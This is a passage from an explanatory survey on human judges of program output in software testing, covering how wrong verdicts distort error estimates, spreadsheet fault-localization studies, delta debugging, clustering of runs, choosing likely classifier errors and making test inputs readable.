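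In *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (2019), people looked for faults in an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate. Those who missed the true fault were slightly more confident than those who found it, and they spent less time on the task (26 minutes compared with 33). Participants also wrote down statements that should or should not follow from the ontology. They were wrong in 10% of the statements that should follow and 24% of those that should not, so people may find it harder to specify what a system must never do.

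The evidence that complexity causes mistakes is weak. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people judged wrong assertions less accurately than right ones. The wrong assertions were slightly more complex, with an average of 4.85 possible paths through the code compared with 4.28, but this difference did not explain the lower accuracy. Staats and colleagues expected students to do better on the stack class, which has 35 statements, than on the matrix and polynomial classes, which have 110 to 150. They found no significant difference, and the undergraduates caught more of the wrong invariants about matrices than about stacks. However, only three to seven students judged each class in each group.

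## What do wrong verdicts do to test results and to the value of checking?

When errors are uncommon, an unreliable judge rejects far more correct outputs than incorrect ones, and the number of rejections is a poor guide to how many outputs are wrong. Such checking can cost more than it saves. Wrong verdicts also mislead people who rely on them to find the cause of a problem. In experiments with spreadsheet users, a single value wrongly marked as correct could hide the faulty formula.

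### Most rejected outputs can be correct

The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and Murali had a sensitivity of 0.49 and a specificity of 0.74. Suppose people with the same rates check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are incorrect.

| | Judged incorrect | Judged correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is incorrect | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Output is correct | 234 | 666 | 900 |
| Total | 283 | 717 | 1,000 |

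The judges reject 283 of the 1,000 outputs, although only 100 are incorrect. Of the rejected outputs, only 49 (about 17%) are incorrect, so anyone who investigates the rejections will find nothing wrong about five times out of six. Of the 717 accepted outputs, 51 (7%) are incorrect, only slightly below the 10% in the original set.

Most rejections are false alarms because there are nine correct outputs for every incorrect one. If half of the outputs were incorrect, as in the experiment, 65% of the same people's rejections would be right.

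### Working back to the true error rate

A team might want to use the verdicts to estimate how often its program is wrong. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *r* the share of outputs that the judge rejects. The rejected outputs consist of errors caught and false alarms, so

*r* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*r* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

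In the example, this is (0.283 + 0.74 − 1) / (0.49 + 0.74 − 1), or 0.023 / 0.23, which recovers the true rate of 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction works well on average but badly for small samples. If the true error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the share of rejected outputs would rise only from 28.3% to 30.6%, a change that chance could easily produce in a small sample. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the rejected share is √(0.283 × 0.717 / 100), or about 0.045. Dividing by 0.23 gives a standard error of about 0.20 for the estimated error rate. An estimate of 10% would be compatible with any true rate from zero to nearly 50%. The formula would give zero or a negative number about a third of the time.

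An estimate from a judge who never made mistakes would have a standard error of 0.03 after 100 outputs. The programmers would need more than 4,000 verdicts to match that.

Even a huge number of verdicts helps only if the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity precisely. The same 28.3% rejection rate would imply an error rate of 1.4% if the specificity were 0.72 instead of 0.74, and 17% if it were 0.76. Kaufman and Murali's estimate of specificity comes from roughly 430 verdicts on correct assertions, so it has a standard error of about 0.02, and either value is quite possible.

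The correction fails completely when a judge can't tell right assertions from wrong ones. Participants rejected 82% of both the right and the wrong assertions about `match_parens`, so *s* + *t* is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The share of rejections would be 82% however many of the assertions were wrong.

The formula's result can also depend heavily on how often a judge accepts bad outputs. METR adjusts only for good patches that maintainers reject, which raises an acceptance rate of 34% to 50%. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches (an invented figure), the full correction would put the share of good patches at 41%.

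### When a check finds no errors

If a person checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the error rate is *b*, the chance of getting *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *b* is about 3/*n*. At a higher error rate, the person would very probably have found at least one error. After 300 outputs without an error, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

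This reasoning assumes that the judge recognises every error. A judge who misses some will find an error in an output with probability *b* × *s*, so the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). With a sensitivity of 0.49, the limit after 300 outputs without a detected error is about 2%. Restoring the 1% limit would take about 612 such outputs.

Somebody also has to resolve the false alarms before the team can say it found no errors. At a specificity of 0.74, about 78 of 300 correct outputs would be flagged as errors.

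The limit is also looser for errors that are hard to see, and approvals from someone who doesn't read the outputs set no limit. If people catch a kind of error only 10% of the time, as with the wrong assertion about `common`, finding none in 300 outputs rules out only rates above 10%.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking an output is worth the money if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the check and its false alarms. Compared with accepting the output unchecked, the average gain is

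*b* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*) × *A* − *C*

where *L* is the loss avoided by catching an error, *A* is the cost of a false alarm and *C* is the cost of the check itself. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of outputs are incorrect, catching an error saves $400, a false alarm costs $20 and a check costs $5.

| Judge | Losses prevented | False alarms | Check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
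| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | $16.00 | −$1.90 | −$5.00 | $9.10 |
| Sensitivity 0.49, specificity 0.74 | $9.80 | −$4.94 | −$5.00 | −$0.14 |

The better judge gains about $9 per check, while the weaker one loses 14 cents. Telling the weaker judge to be more suspicious would hardly help. With the same ability to tell right from wrong (a *d′* of 0.62), this judge could at best catch about 65% of errors while rejecting 41% of correct outputs, which would gain about 25 cents per check.

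Checking becomes less valuable as a program improves. At these prices, checking with the better judge breaks even when 2.2% of outputs are incorrect, and with the weaker one at 5.1%. Even with a perfect judge, it would lose money if fewer than 1.25% of outputs were incorrect. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as they do in visual search, the value of checking falls even faster.

But the cost of an error can matter more than the judge's skill. If catching an error saved $4,000 instead of $400, even the weaker judge's checks would gain $88 each. Unreliable checking can be worth paying for when errors are expensive, although the weaker judge would still miss half of them.

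*L* is hard to estimate, partly because catching an error doesn't prevent loss until somebody finds and fixes the cause. A wrong verdict can also make the cause harder to find and fix.

### Spreadsheet users who marked values right or wrong

In the early 2000s, researchers at Oregon State University built a spreadsheet system for people who don't program for a living. Users can put a checkmark on a value they think is correct and an X-mark on one they think is wrong. A wrong checkmark is a miss, and a wrong X-mark is a false alarm.

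A wrong value often comes from a faulty formula in another cell. When a user places an X-mark on a value, the system shades the formula cells that contributed to it, using darker shades for those more likely to contain the fault. Finding the faulty part of a program is called fault localization.

Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, asked ten business students to think aloud while they tested and corrected two spreadsheets, one for course grades and one for payroll, each with five planted faults. The five students who had the shading placed 241 checkmarks, of which 11 (4.6%) were wrong. None of their 15 X-marks were wrong, according to a fuller account of the study by Ruthruff, Prabhakararao and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive, Visual Fault Localization Support for End-User Programmers*.

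The 4.6% is the share of accepted values that were wrong, like the 7% in the table of 1,000 outputs. It isn't the share of wrong values that the students missed, and nobody reported how many wrong values they left unmarked. The students could also skip any cell they weren't sure about, which people judging a fixed list of assertions couldn't do.

The students were much more careful with X-marks than with checkmarks. On ten occasions, their comments showed that they were unsure about a checkmark they were placing. One student said "I think that one's right for now" when placing a checkmark, but removed an X-mark from another cell because he had doubts about it. Ruthruff and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to contradict a computer's calculations. In signal detection terms, the students had a high criterion for calling a value wrong, which makes their X-marks trustworthy and their checkmarks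 less so.

### How one checkmark hid a faulty formula

The system gives each suspect cell a score of

max(1, 2 × *X* − *V*)

where *X* is the number of X-marks on the cell and on values that depend on it, and *V* is the number of checkmarks on them. A score of 1 or 2 means a "low" likelihood of a fault, and 10 or more means "very high". A checkmark also blocks the effect of X-marks further along the chain of calculations. If every X-mark that could reach a cell is blocked, the cell gets the faintest shade, "very low".

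In the grades spreadsheet, the total score depends partly on the weighted midterm. One student put a checkmark on the weighted midterm, although its formula was faulty. (Ruthruff and colleagues illustrate this kind of fault with a formula that multiplies the midterm by 0.4 instead of 0.3.) Later he noticed that the total was wrong and gave it an X-mark.

The total then had a score of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, or "low". The weighted midterm should have had the same score, which would have made it one of the two darkest cells. Instead, the student's checkmark blocked the X-mark, so the faulty cell had the same faint shade as five others. He knew that the formula for the total was right, so the shading didn't help him. Finding the fault took him more than six of the 15 minutes allowed for the task. Another student in a similar situation did nothing for nearly seven minutes.

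Of the 11 wrong checkmarks, four combined with X-marks to produce misleading shading, and all four hindered the search for a fault. Prabhakararao and colleagues found that these mistakes affected three of the five students.

Program dicing, a less cautious method, removes from suspicion everything that contributed to a value judged correct, so the student's checkmark would have ruled out the faulty formula altogether. Dicing is guaranteed to keep the fault under suspicion only if the tester has identified every wrong value and certain other conditions hold. The Oregon State system was designed with users' mistakes in mind, and keeps at least a faint shade on every formula cell that contributed to a value with an X-mark.

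### More mistakes on a harder spreadsheet

Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, repeated the task with 20 students who had no programming experience. The spreadsheets were again one for grades and a larger, more difficult one for payroll, each with five faults. The table shows the share of marks that were wrong in each study.

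| Study and spreadsheet | Checkmarks that were wrong | X-marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhakararao and colleagues, both | 4.6% | 0% |
| Ruthruff and colleagues, grades | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Ruthruff and colleagues, payroll | 20.6% | 3.3% |

The paper also says that just under 25% of all marks were wrong, and Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, repeat this figure. If the rates in the table are correct, the figure can't be, because no average of those rates can exceed 20.6%. It may come from adding the two payroll percentages, which gives 23.9%.

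Even the lower rates affected most debugging sessions. Ruthruff and colleagues defined a session as running from a student's first X-mark to the last mark before the student edited a formula. At least one wrong mark was present in 23 of the 31 sessions (74%).

They then replayed the students' marks through three methods of judging how suspicious each cell is. The first counts all the marks on values that a cell contributed to, and the second also applies the blocking rule. The third is based only on the cells that directly use the cell being judged. To measure how helpful the shading was, they subtracted the average shade of the correct cells from that of the faulty ones. A result of 1 means the faulty cells were one shade darker on average, and a negative result means the correct cells looked more suspicious.

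The table shows this difference at the end of the sessions. The figures for sessions without wrong marks are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Method | Grades: wrong marks / none | Payroll: wrong marks / none |
|---|---|---|
| Count all marks | −0.1 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| Add blocking | 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| Direct users of the cell only | 0.6 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.6 |

In five of the six comparisons, the shading was less helpful when the student had made a marking mistake. Only eight sessions had no such mistakes, so the sizes of these differences are very rough. The mistakes may not explain all of the difference, because students probably made more of them when the fault was hard to find anyway.

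In the grades sessions with wrong marks, counting all the marks made the correct cells look slightly more suspicious than the faulty ones, while the other two methods still made the faulty cells look more suspicious. The difference between the methods was statistically significant. The third method also needs the least computation.

Because the students' X-marks were more reliable than their checkmarks, Ruthruff and colleagues advise designers to give X-marks more weight. The scoring formula already counts each X-mark twice, but many careless checkmarks can still outweigh an X-mark. In 2005, Phalgune and colleagues tested a safeguard against this and found that it significantly improved the system's feedback.

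### Changing verdicts on purpose

A cleaner way to measure the damage is to take correct verdicts, change one or two of them, and see what happens to the search. Hofer and Wotawa (2015), in *Fault Localization in the Light of Faulty User Input*, did this with 218 faulty versions of 33 spreadsheets. They ranked the suspect cells by a measure called the Ochiai coefficient,

*w* / √(*W* × *n*)

where *W* is the number of values the user has judged wrong, *w* is how many of those the cell contributed to, and *n* is how many judged values it contributed to in total, right or wrong.

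In one of their examples, an employee notices that a wage is too low. The user judges four values and finds two wrong, in cells H4 and J3. Cell E7 contributed to both wrong values and to neither of the correct ones, so it scores 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1 and ties for first place with one other cell. J3 contributed only to its own value, so it scores 1 / √(2 × 1), or 0.71.

If the user had overlooked the error in H4 and judged that value correct, E7 would score 1 / √(1 × 2), or 0.71, while J3 would score 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1 and rank first alone. If the fault is in E7, the user would then start by inspecting a correct formula.

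Hofer and Wotawa found that, across the faulty spreadsheets, one wrong verdict doubled the effort of finding the fault in 8.2% of cases, and two wrong verdicts doubled it in 18.6%. Most single mistakes therefore did less damage than the checkmark on the weighted midterm, but a second mistake raised the risk considerably.

Users who judge many values will probably make at least one mistake. Hofer and Wotawa assume that 3% to 5% of verdicts are wrong, which would give someone who judges ten cells a 26% to 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict. They took that error rate from studies of people writing formulas, though, and judging values may be harder or easier. At the 20.6% error rate for checkmarks on the Oregon State payroll spreadsheet, ten checkmarks have a 90% chance of including at least one wrong one, if the mistakes are independent.

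Professional testers face a similar problem, since many still rely on human judgments and hand-written oracles. *First, Debug the Test Oracle* (2015) describes the risk of error in both as high. A program that learns from people's verdicts can also learn their mistakes. When a search for a fault is making no progress, rechecking the verdicts may be quicker than continuing to read the code. The student who spent six minutes looking for the faulty midterm formula might have found it sooner by recalculating the values he had already approved.

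## How can fewer outputs be put before a person?

A tool can reduce what a person has to check by dropping redundant tests, cutting unneeded parts out of a test, grouping similar runs so that the person checks only one from each group, or picking the outputs most likely to be wrong. In one experiment, people who had help picking suspicious outputs found nearly twice as many errors in ten minutes as people without it. But these methods all skip outputs that look safe, and some of those are wrong. A sample of suspicious outputs also makes the tested program seem much worse than it is, unless the tester corrects for how the sample was chosen.

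### Dropping tests that run the same code

Test-suite reduction selects a small set of tests that runs as much of the program as the full set. Finding the smallest set can take too long, so tools often use a small set that may not be the smallest. They keep the test that runs the most branches, cross off those branches, and repeat with the remaining branches until none are left.

Suppose a tester has three orders for the shop with the faulty discount, worth €50, €100 and €150. The code gives the discount only above €100, so the first two orders take the "no discount" branch and the third takes the "discount" branch. Two tests are enough to cover both branches, and the tool may well keep €50 and €150. The tester then has a third fewer outputs to check but never sees the €100 order, the only one with a wrong price. A correct program would have sent that order down the "discount" branch, but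 the tool selects tests by the branches they take in the faulty code, so it treats the €100 order as redundant.

Some test generators try to produce a small set of tests from the start. In 2010, Mark Harman and others described one that targets the most deeply nested code, because a test has to pass through many other branches to get there. EvoSuite evolves whole sets of tests at once, favouring those that cover more code with fewer steps. Its users still had about 47 tests to read for one small class.

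### Shortening an input that makes a program fail

A single test can also contain far more than it needs. A randomly generated test might call 50 methods when only three affect the result, and a person who wants to understand it has to read all 50. Delta debugging removes the excess automatically. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, give this procedure:

1. Split the input into two pieces and run the program on each. If it fails on one piece alone, keep only that piece and start again.
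2. Otherwise, leave out one piece at a time and run the program on the rest. If it still fails, discard the missing piece and continue with the others.
3. If the program no longer fails in any of these runs, cut the pieces in half and repeat.
4. Stop when every piece is a single element, such as a line or a character, and the failure disappears whichever one is left out.

In one of their examples, the input has eight elements and the program fails only if elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present.

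| What the algorithm tries | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each half | 1234, 5678 | No failure, so use smaller pieces |
| Each quarter | 12, 34, 56, 78 | No failure |
| All but one quarter | 345678, 125678 | The second fails, so drop 3 and 4 |
| All but one of the remaining pairs | 5678, 1278 | The second fails, so drop 5 and 6 |
| Each remaining element | 1, 2, 7, 8 | No failure |
| All but one element | 278, 178 | The second fails, so drop 2 |
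| All but one element again | 78, 18, 17 | No failure, so stop at 178 |

Hildebrandt and Zeller count 19 runs. Two repeat earlier runs (5678 and 78), so a tool that stores its results needs only 17.

For an input of *n* elements, the algorithm needs at most *n*² + 3*n* runs, or at most 2 log₂ *n* if one element causes the failure by itself. For a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler, these limits are about 572,000 and 19. The algorithm took 733 runs, which lasted about half a minute, and cut the program to 77 characters. It also reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line.

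The result isn't always the shortest input that fails. The 77 characters include `+0`, and deleting either character alone produces invalid C. Deleting both might leave a shorter program that still crashes the compiler, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to try that. It can also end with an input that triggers a different bug. In the GCC example, the automatic check tested only whether the compiler had crashed, so it would have accepted a smaller input that caused a crash for another reason.

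Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a variant that shrinks a failing input while also growing a working one, until the two differ by a single element. For an HTML tag that crashed Mozilla, seven runs narrowed the difference to the tag's opening bracket. A developer can then compare two nearly identical runs to see where they diverge.

Both versions need a verdict after every run. A computer can give that verdict when the failure is a crash. But if only a person can recognise the failure, shortening the test in the eight-element example would take 17 human verdicts, far more work than reading the original. For human oracles, the procedure is more useful with a different condition that a computer can check, such as whether the shortened test still runs a particular branch. The person then judges only the short version. The risk is that the procedure removes a step that was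 needed to produce the wrong output but not to reach the branch.

### Checking one run from each group

Cluster analysis sorts runs into groups so that a person can check one or a few from each. A tool records a profile of each run, such as how often it called each function, then treats these counts as coordinates and groups runs that lie close together. Suppose a shop program processes three orders, calling the pricing function 3, 4 and 3 times and the refund function 0, 0 and 5 times. The first two runs are a distance of 1 apart, while the third is at least 5 away from both, so the tool would put the third in its own group.

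Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001), in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, compared several ways of choosing runs from such groups. They found more failures by choosing from the groups than by choosing at random, probably because failing runs often do something unusual and so end up in small groups.

Suppose that 1,000 runs form one group of 950 and five groups of 10. Ten runs fail, and they make up one of the small groups. A tester who checks one run from each of the six groups is certain to check a failing run, though the tester must still recognise the failure. If the tester picks six runs at random instead, the chance of including a failing run is only about 6%.

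This advantage disappears when a wrong run executes the same code as a right one. The €100 order calls the same functions as the €50 order, so both go into the same group, and the tester will probably pick some other order from it. Clustering and test-suite reduction can therefore both miss this kind of failure, at least when they compare runs only by which code ran.

### Picking the predictions most likely to be wrong

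Sometimes only one person can judge whether an output is correct. If an email program has learned to sort messages into folders, only its user can decide which folder is right, and no user wants to check thousands of messages. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. They looked for ways to choose a few predictions that are likely to be wrong for the user to check.

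They tested three rules. The confidence rule starts with the predictions to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability of being right. For example, if the classifier gives a message a 40% chance of being about cars and a 35% chance of being about motorcycles, it labels the message "cars" with little confidence.

The distance rule starts with the messages least similar to the ones the classifier learned from. It represents each message as a list of word counts and measures the angle between two lists. The distance between two messages is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common.

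The third rule finds the 20 words that best distinguish the categories and starts with the messages that contain the fewest of them. A message without any of these words gives the classifier little evidence for choosing a category.

Groce and colleagues first compared the rules without human participants, using the existing labels as the ground truth. They paired three collections of text (newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and emails from the company Enron) with two learning methods, making six combinations. For each combination, they trained classifiers on 100 to 2,000 examples and used each rule to select 5 to 25 predictions to check.

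All three rules found significantly more errors than random choice in every combination, and the confidence rule did best in five of the six. The most accurate classifier was wrong about 3.5% of the Reuters stories, but 63% of the predictions chosen by the confidence rule were wrong. The researchers also tried two rules that resemble what people might do without help, such as checking the most typical examples of each category. These two rules were usually no better than random choice, because even a poor classifier gets typical examples right.

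A person's rejections are also more likely to be right when a higher share of the predictions are wrong. If judges have the same sensitivity and specificity as Kaufman and Murali's programmers (0.49 and 0.74), only about 6% of their rejections will be right when 3.5% of the predictions are wrong, compared with 76% when 63% are wrong. This assumes that the chosen predictions are no harder to judge than the rest, but a message that confuses the classifier may also confuse a person.

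The confidence rule can't find errors the classifier is sure about, which Groce and colleagues call surprise failures. The distance rule sometimes can, because a message can be very different from the training examples even when the classifier is confident about it. The researchers varied the confidence level that counts as a surprise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the distance rule beat random choice at every level in three of the six combinations.

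### Ten minutes with 200 messages

The simulations assumed that every verdict was correct, so the team also ran an experiment with 48 people, most of them students and none studying computer science. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011) had already reported the same experiment in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*. Participants saw 200 newsgroup messages that a classifier had labelled as being about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. About 30 of the labels were wrong, and participants had ten minutes to find as many of these errors as they could. They did this four times with different messages, once with each rule and once without help.

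The system marked the messages it recommended checking, but people could check any they liked. The last column of the table is about one of the hardest errors to find, a short message asking for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier had labelled it with high confidence as about computers.

| What the system recommended | Average errors found, out of 30 | People who found the hard error |
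|---|---|---|
| Predictions with the lowest confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Messages least like the training examples | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Messages with the fewest informative words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |
| Nothing | 6.5 | Not given |

The confidence rule helped people find the most errors overall, but most people using it missed the hard message. The third rule put that message at the top of the list because it contained none of the 20 informative words. The researchers suggested that a tester could get some of both benefits by taking a few messages from each rule, but they didn't test this.

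Even with the best rule, people found only about 40% of the errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recommendations, because the unaided version lacked a second feature. Whenever a person marked a label as right or wrong, the system copied that verdict to similar messages with the same label. An average of 55 actions by a participant produced verdicts on 117 of the 200 messages.

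The copied verdicts were less useful than this suggests. About 92% of the copied approvals were right, the same share as for the participants' own approvals, and Groce and colleagues concluded that people could safely skip those messages. But 85% of the labels were right to begin with, so approving everything would have done almost as well. Someone who skipped all of the roughly 55 copied approvals in a session would overlook about four errors. Only 19% of the copied rejections were right, compared with about 15% if labels were rejected at random.

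The system probably copied verdicts too freely, because it treated two messages as similar if they scored above 0.05 on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that rejections might need a different threshold from approvals. Any method that applies one verdict to several outputs repeats the person's mistakes across them and adds new errors when it copies a correct verdict to an output it doesn't fit.

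More recent projects also choose what people see by how suspicious it looks. Becker and colleagues' filter for failing tests at Meta and Ansari and colleagues' audit of physics questions both work this way, so they can miss problems that don't raise suspicion.

It is also less clear how to measure confidence for reports and other long answers. An email classifier gives one probability for each folder, but a language model's market report contains hundreds of claims. A tool could ask the model the same question several times and send people the claims on which its answers differ. This would still miss a false claim that the model repeats every time, which is the equivalent of a surprise failure.

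### Estimating the error rate from a chosen sample

The classifier is wrong only 3.5% of the time, but 63% of the checked predictions are wrong because the rule selects predictions that are likely to be errors. A tester who sees only this sample might conclude that the classifier is much less accurate than it is. Checking more predictions with the same rule won't remove this bias until the tester has checked nearly all of them.

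If the outputs are in groups, the tester can correct for the bias by multiplying each group's error rate by the group's share of all outputs and adding up the results. This is called stratified sampling. In the clustering example, one of the six checked runs (17%) failed. But the failing run came from a group with 1% of all runs, so the estimate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 1%, which is the true rate. One run is far too small a sample from a group of 950, so in practice the tester would check more runs from that group.

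More generally, the tester can give each output *i* a known probability *πᵢ* of being checked. The estimated error rate for *N* outputs is then

(1 / *N*) × Σ (*eᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the checked outputs, and *eᵢ* is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. An output with a 1 in 20 chance of being checked counts 20 times, because it stands for about 20 outputs like it.

Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs, and a tool flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. A person checks 50 suspicious outputs and finds 30 errors, then checks 50 ordinary ones and finds one. The error rate among the checked outputs is 31%. But each checked suspicious output represents 20 suspicious outputs, and each checked ordinary one represents 180 ordinary outputs, so the estimated total is 30 × 20 + 1 × 180 = 780 errors, or 7.8% of all outputs.

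If the true rates are 60% among suspicious outputs and 2% among ordinary ones, the tester can expect the following results from 100 checks:

| Suspicious / ordinary outputs checked | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |
| 50 / 50 | 31 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 28 / 72 | 18 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 100 chosen at random from all | 8 | 2.7 percentage points |

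A tester who wants to find as many errors as possible should therefore check only suspicious outputs, while one who wants the most precise estimate of the error rate should check mostly ordinary ones. Splitting the checks evenly is a good compromise here, because it finds about four times as many errors as random choice and also estimates the error rate more precisely.

Weighting can't help if some outputs had no chance of being checked, as in the first row. The tester can then give only a lower limit, such as the 43% of physics questions that Ansari and colleagues found defective. That figure counts every question they didn't examine as sound. About 88% of the questions they did examine were defective.

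The weights also magnify human mistakes. In the example, a single false alarm on an ordinary output would add 180 nonexistent errors and raise the estimated error rate by 1.8 percentage points. It makes sense to have a second person check rejections in the ordinary group, since they are few and each has a large effect. But rechecking only the rejections would leave missed errors uncorrected, so the estimate could then be too low.

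### Asking about values inside the program

After a test fails, a developer looking for the faulty code may have to judge many intermediate values. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents Enlighten, a tool that chooses which values to ask about. It shows the developer one method call with its input and output values, and asks whether those values are right.

In one example, a test puts a number on a stack, clears the stack, calls `pop` to remove the top item, and then calls `peek` to look at the top item. The program crashes at `peek`. The fault is in `pop`, which should do nothing when the stack is empty but instead reduces the recorded size from 0 to −1.

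Enlighten scores each line of code with a version of the Ochiai coefficient, the measure that Hofer and Wotawa used to rank spreadsheet cells. A line scores higher if failing tests run it and lower if passing tests do. Only the failing test runs the line in `clear`, so that line scores 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1. The failing test and a passing test both run the line in `pop`. Enlighten counts an ordinary passing test as 0.1, so that line scores 1 / √(1 × 1.1), or about 0.95. The first query is therefore about `clear`.

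The developer sees that `clear` set the size to 0 and answers that this is correct. Enlighten treats the answer as a new passing test with a full weight of 1, which lowers the score of `clear` to 1 / √(1 × 2), or 0.71. The next question is about `peek`. The developer notices that the size was already −1 when `peek` started and marks that input as wrong.

Enlighten now looks for whatever produced the −1. It multiplies a value's score by one plus the number of known wrong values that depend on it. Two of them, the −1 and the crash, depend on the size that `pop` produced, so that size scores 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, the highest. The third question shows the developer that the size was 0 before `pop` and −1 after it, which reveals the fault.

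Li and colleagues tested the tool on 27 real faults and 1,780 planted ones in three Java libraries. A program answered the tool's questions by comparing each value with the one from the corrected code. Ten questions or fewer were enough for 23 of the real faults (85%) and about 97% of the planted ones. One question was enough for 11 of the real faults.

When the simulated developer accepted 30% of wrong values, Enlighten needed 43% more questions on average but still found more than 99.8% of the faults it could find with perfect answers. These misses were random, though, so a second question about the same fault had a good chance of getting the right answer, whereas somebody who misunderstands what a method should do is likely to make the same mistake again.

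The researchers didn't simulate false alarms, in which a developer marks a correct output as wrong. They considered false alarms less likely, but these could do more damage. When a developer marks an output as wrong, Enlighten searches only the code that ran during that call. If the output was right, the fault may be in code the tool no longer searches.

Li and colleagues also ran two experiments with 12 graduate students each. Every student looked for one fault with Enlighten and another with their usual debugging methods. In the easier experiment, everybody found both faults, taking an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without it. In the harder one, all 12 students found their fault with Enlighten, in an average of 9.5 minutes. Only seven found their fault without it, taking an average of 23.2 minutes.

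These improvements are large, but they come from only four faults, and the researchers chose faults for which a plain ranking of suspicious lines works badly. Students in both conditions could also ask what a method was supposed to do, because people in trial runs had given up when they didn't understand the code. Enlighten can pick out the value most worth checking, but the developer still needs to know what that value should be.

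## How can each judgment be made easier and more accurate?

The largest recorded improvement comes from asking people smaller questions. In one experiment, programmers who read the code themselves correctly told real bugs from false warnings only 33% of the time. When a tool reduced each warning to between one and three short questions, they were right 90% of the time and took a fifth as long. Readable test inputs usually save time too, though they sometimes make people less accurate. When a computer can check a proof, people only have to judge whether it proves the right thing. Advice from an AI helps less reliably, because somebody has to judge the advice as well.

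### Starting from inputs that people wrote

*Reducing qualitative human oracle costs associated with automatically generated test data* (McMinn, Stevenson and Harman, 2010) proposes using knowledge from programmers, source code and documentation to make generated test inputs look more like those a program receives in real use. One way to do this is seeding. A test generator normally starts from random values and changes them until they run the part of the program it is targeting. With seeding, it starts from an example that a person wrote, such as a quick check left over from development. If it changes the example only a little, the result still looks familiar.

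*An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs* (Afshan and McMinn, 2011) describes planned experiments to see whether such knowledge saves testers' time. Afshan (2013) reports the results in *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data*. Students and online workers supplied example inputs for 14 short Java methods, and a generator produced new inputs with and without these examples. For each method, about 84 online workers read a description of what it does and wrote down what it should return for eight inputs. Afshan discarded each worker's first two answers as practice and excluded anyone who got fewer than half right.

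The table shows five of the methods. Its last column gives the share of small artificial faults that the inputs would expose if every verdict were right.

| Method | Seconds per correct answer: unseeded / seeded | Correct answers: unseeded / seeded | Faults exposed: unseeded / seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | 61 / 18 | 70% / 88% | 83% / 84% |
| Days between two dates | 55 / 42 | 18% / 92% | 92% / 91% |
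| Is this a valid host name? | 11 / 7 | 84% / 93% | 22% / 85% |
| Is this a valid email address? | 6 / 9 | 95% / 79% | 56% / 80% |
| Is this a valid chemical number? | 6 / 53 | 95% / 69% | 3% / 89% |

Seeding made correct answers significantly faster for nine of the 14 methods and slower for four. The slower cases show why time per verdict can be a misleading measure. The last method in the table checks the registry numbers that chemists use for substances, such as 7732-18-5 for water. Without seeding, every input was something like "q5'fy#ap%FAUm", which anyone can reject at a glance. With seeding, some inputs were real registry numbers, and people had to check the final digit. For water, this means multiplying the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on from the right:

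8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

The sum ends in 5, so the number is valid. People took almost nine times as long to judge the seeded inputs as the nonsense ones, and they made more mistakes. But the nonsense inputs could expose only 3% of the artificial faults, so judging them quickly was of little use.

### Scoring how much a string looks like a word

Seeding works only if somebody supplies examples. Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson (2013), in *Evolving Readable String Test Inputs Using a Natural Language Model*, replaced the examples with a score for how much a string resembles ordinary English. They calculated it from the novel *Moby Dick*, by counting how often each character follows each other character. For a string of *n* characters, the score is

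(*P*(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × *P*(*c*₃ | *c*₂) × … × *P*(*cₙ* | *cₙ*₋₁))^(1/*n*)

where *P*(*c*₂ | *c*₁) is the probability that the second character follows the first. Taking the *n*th root stops the score from favouring short strings, because multiplying more probabilities always gives a smaller number.

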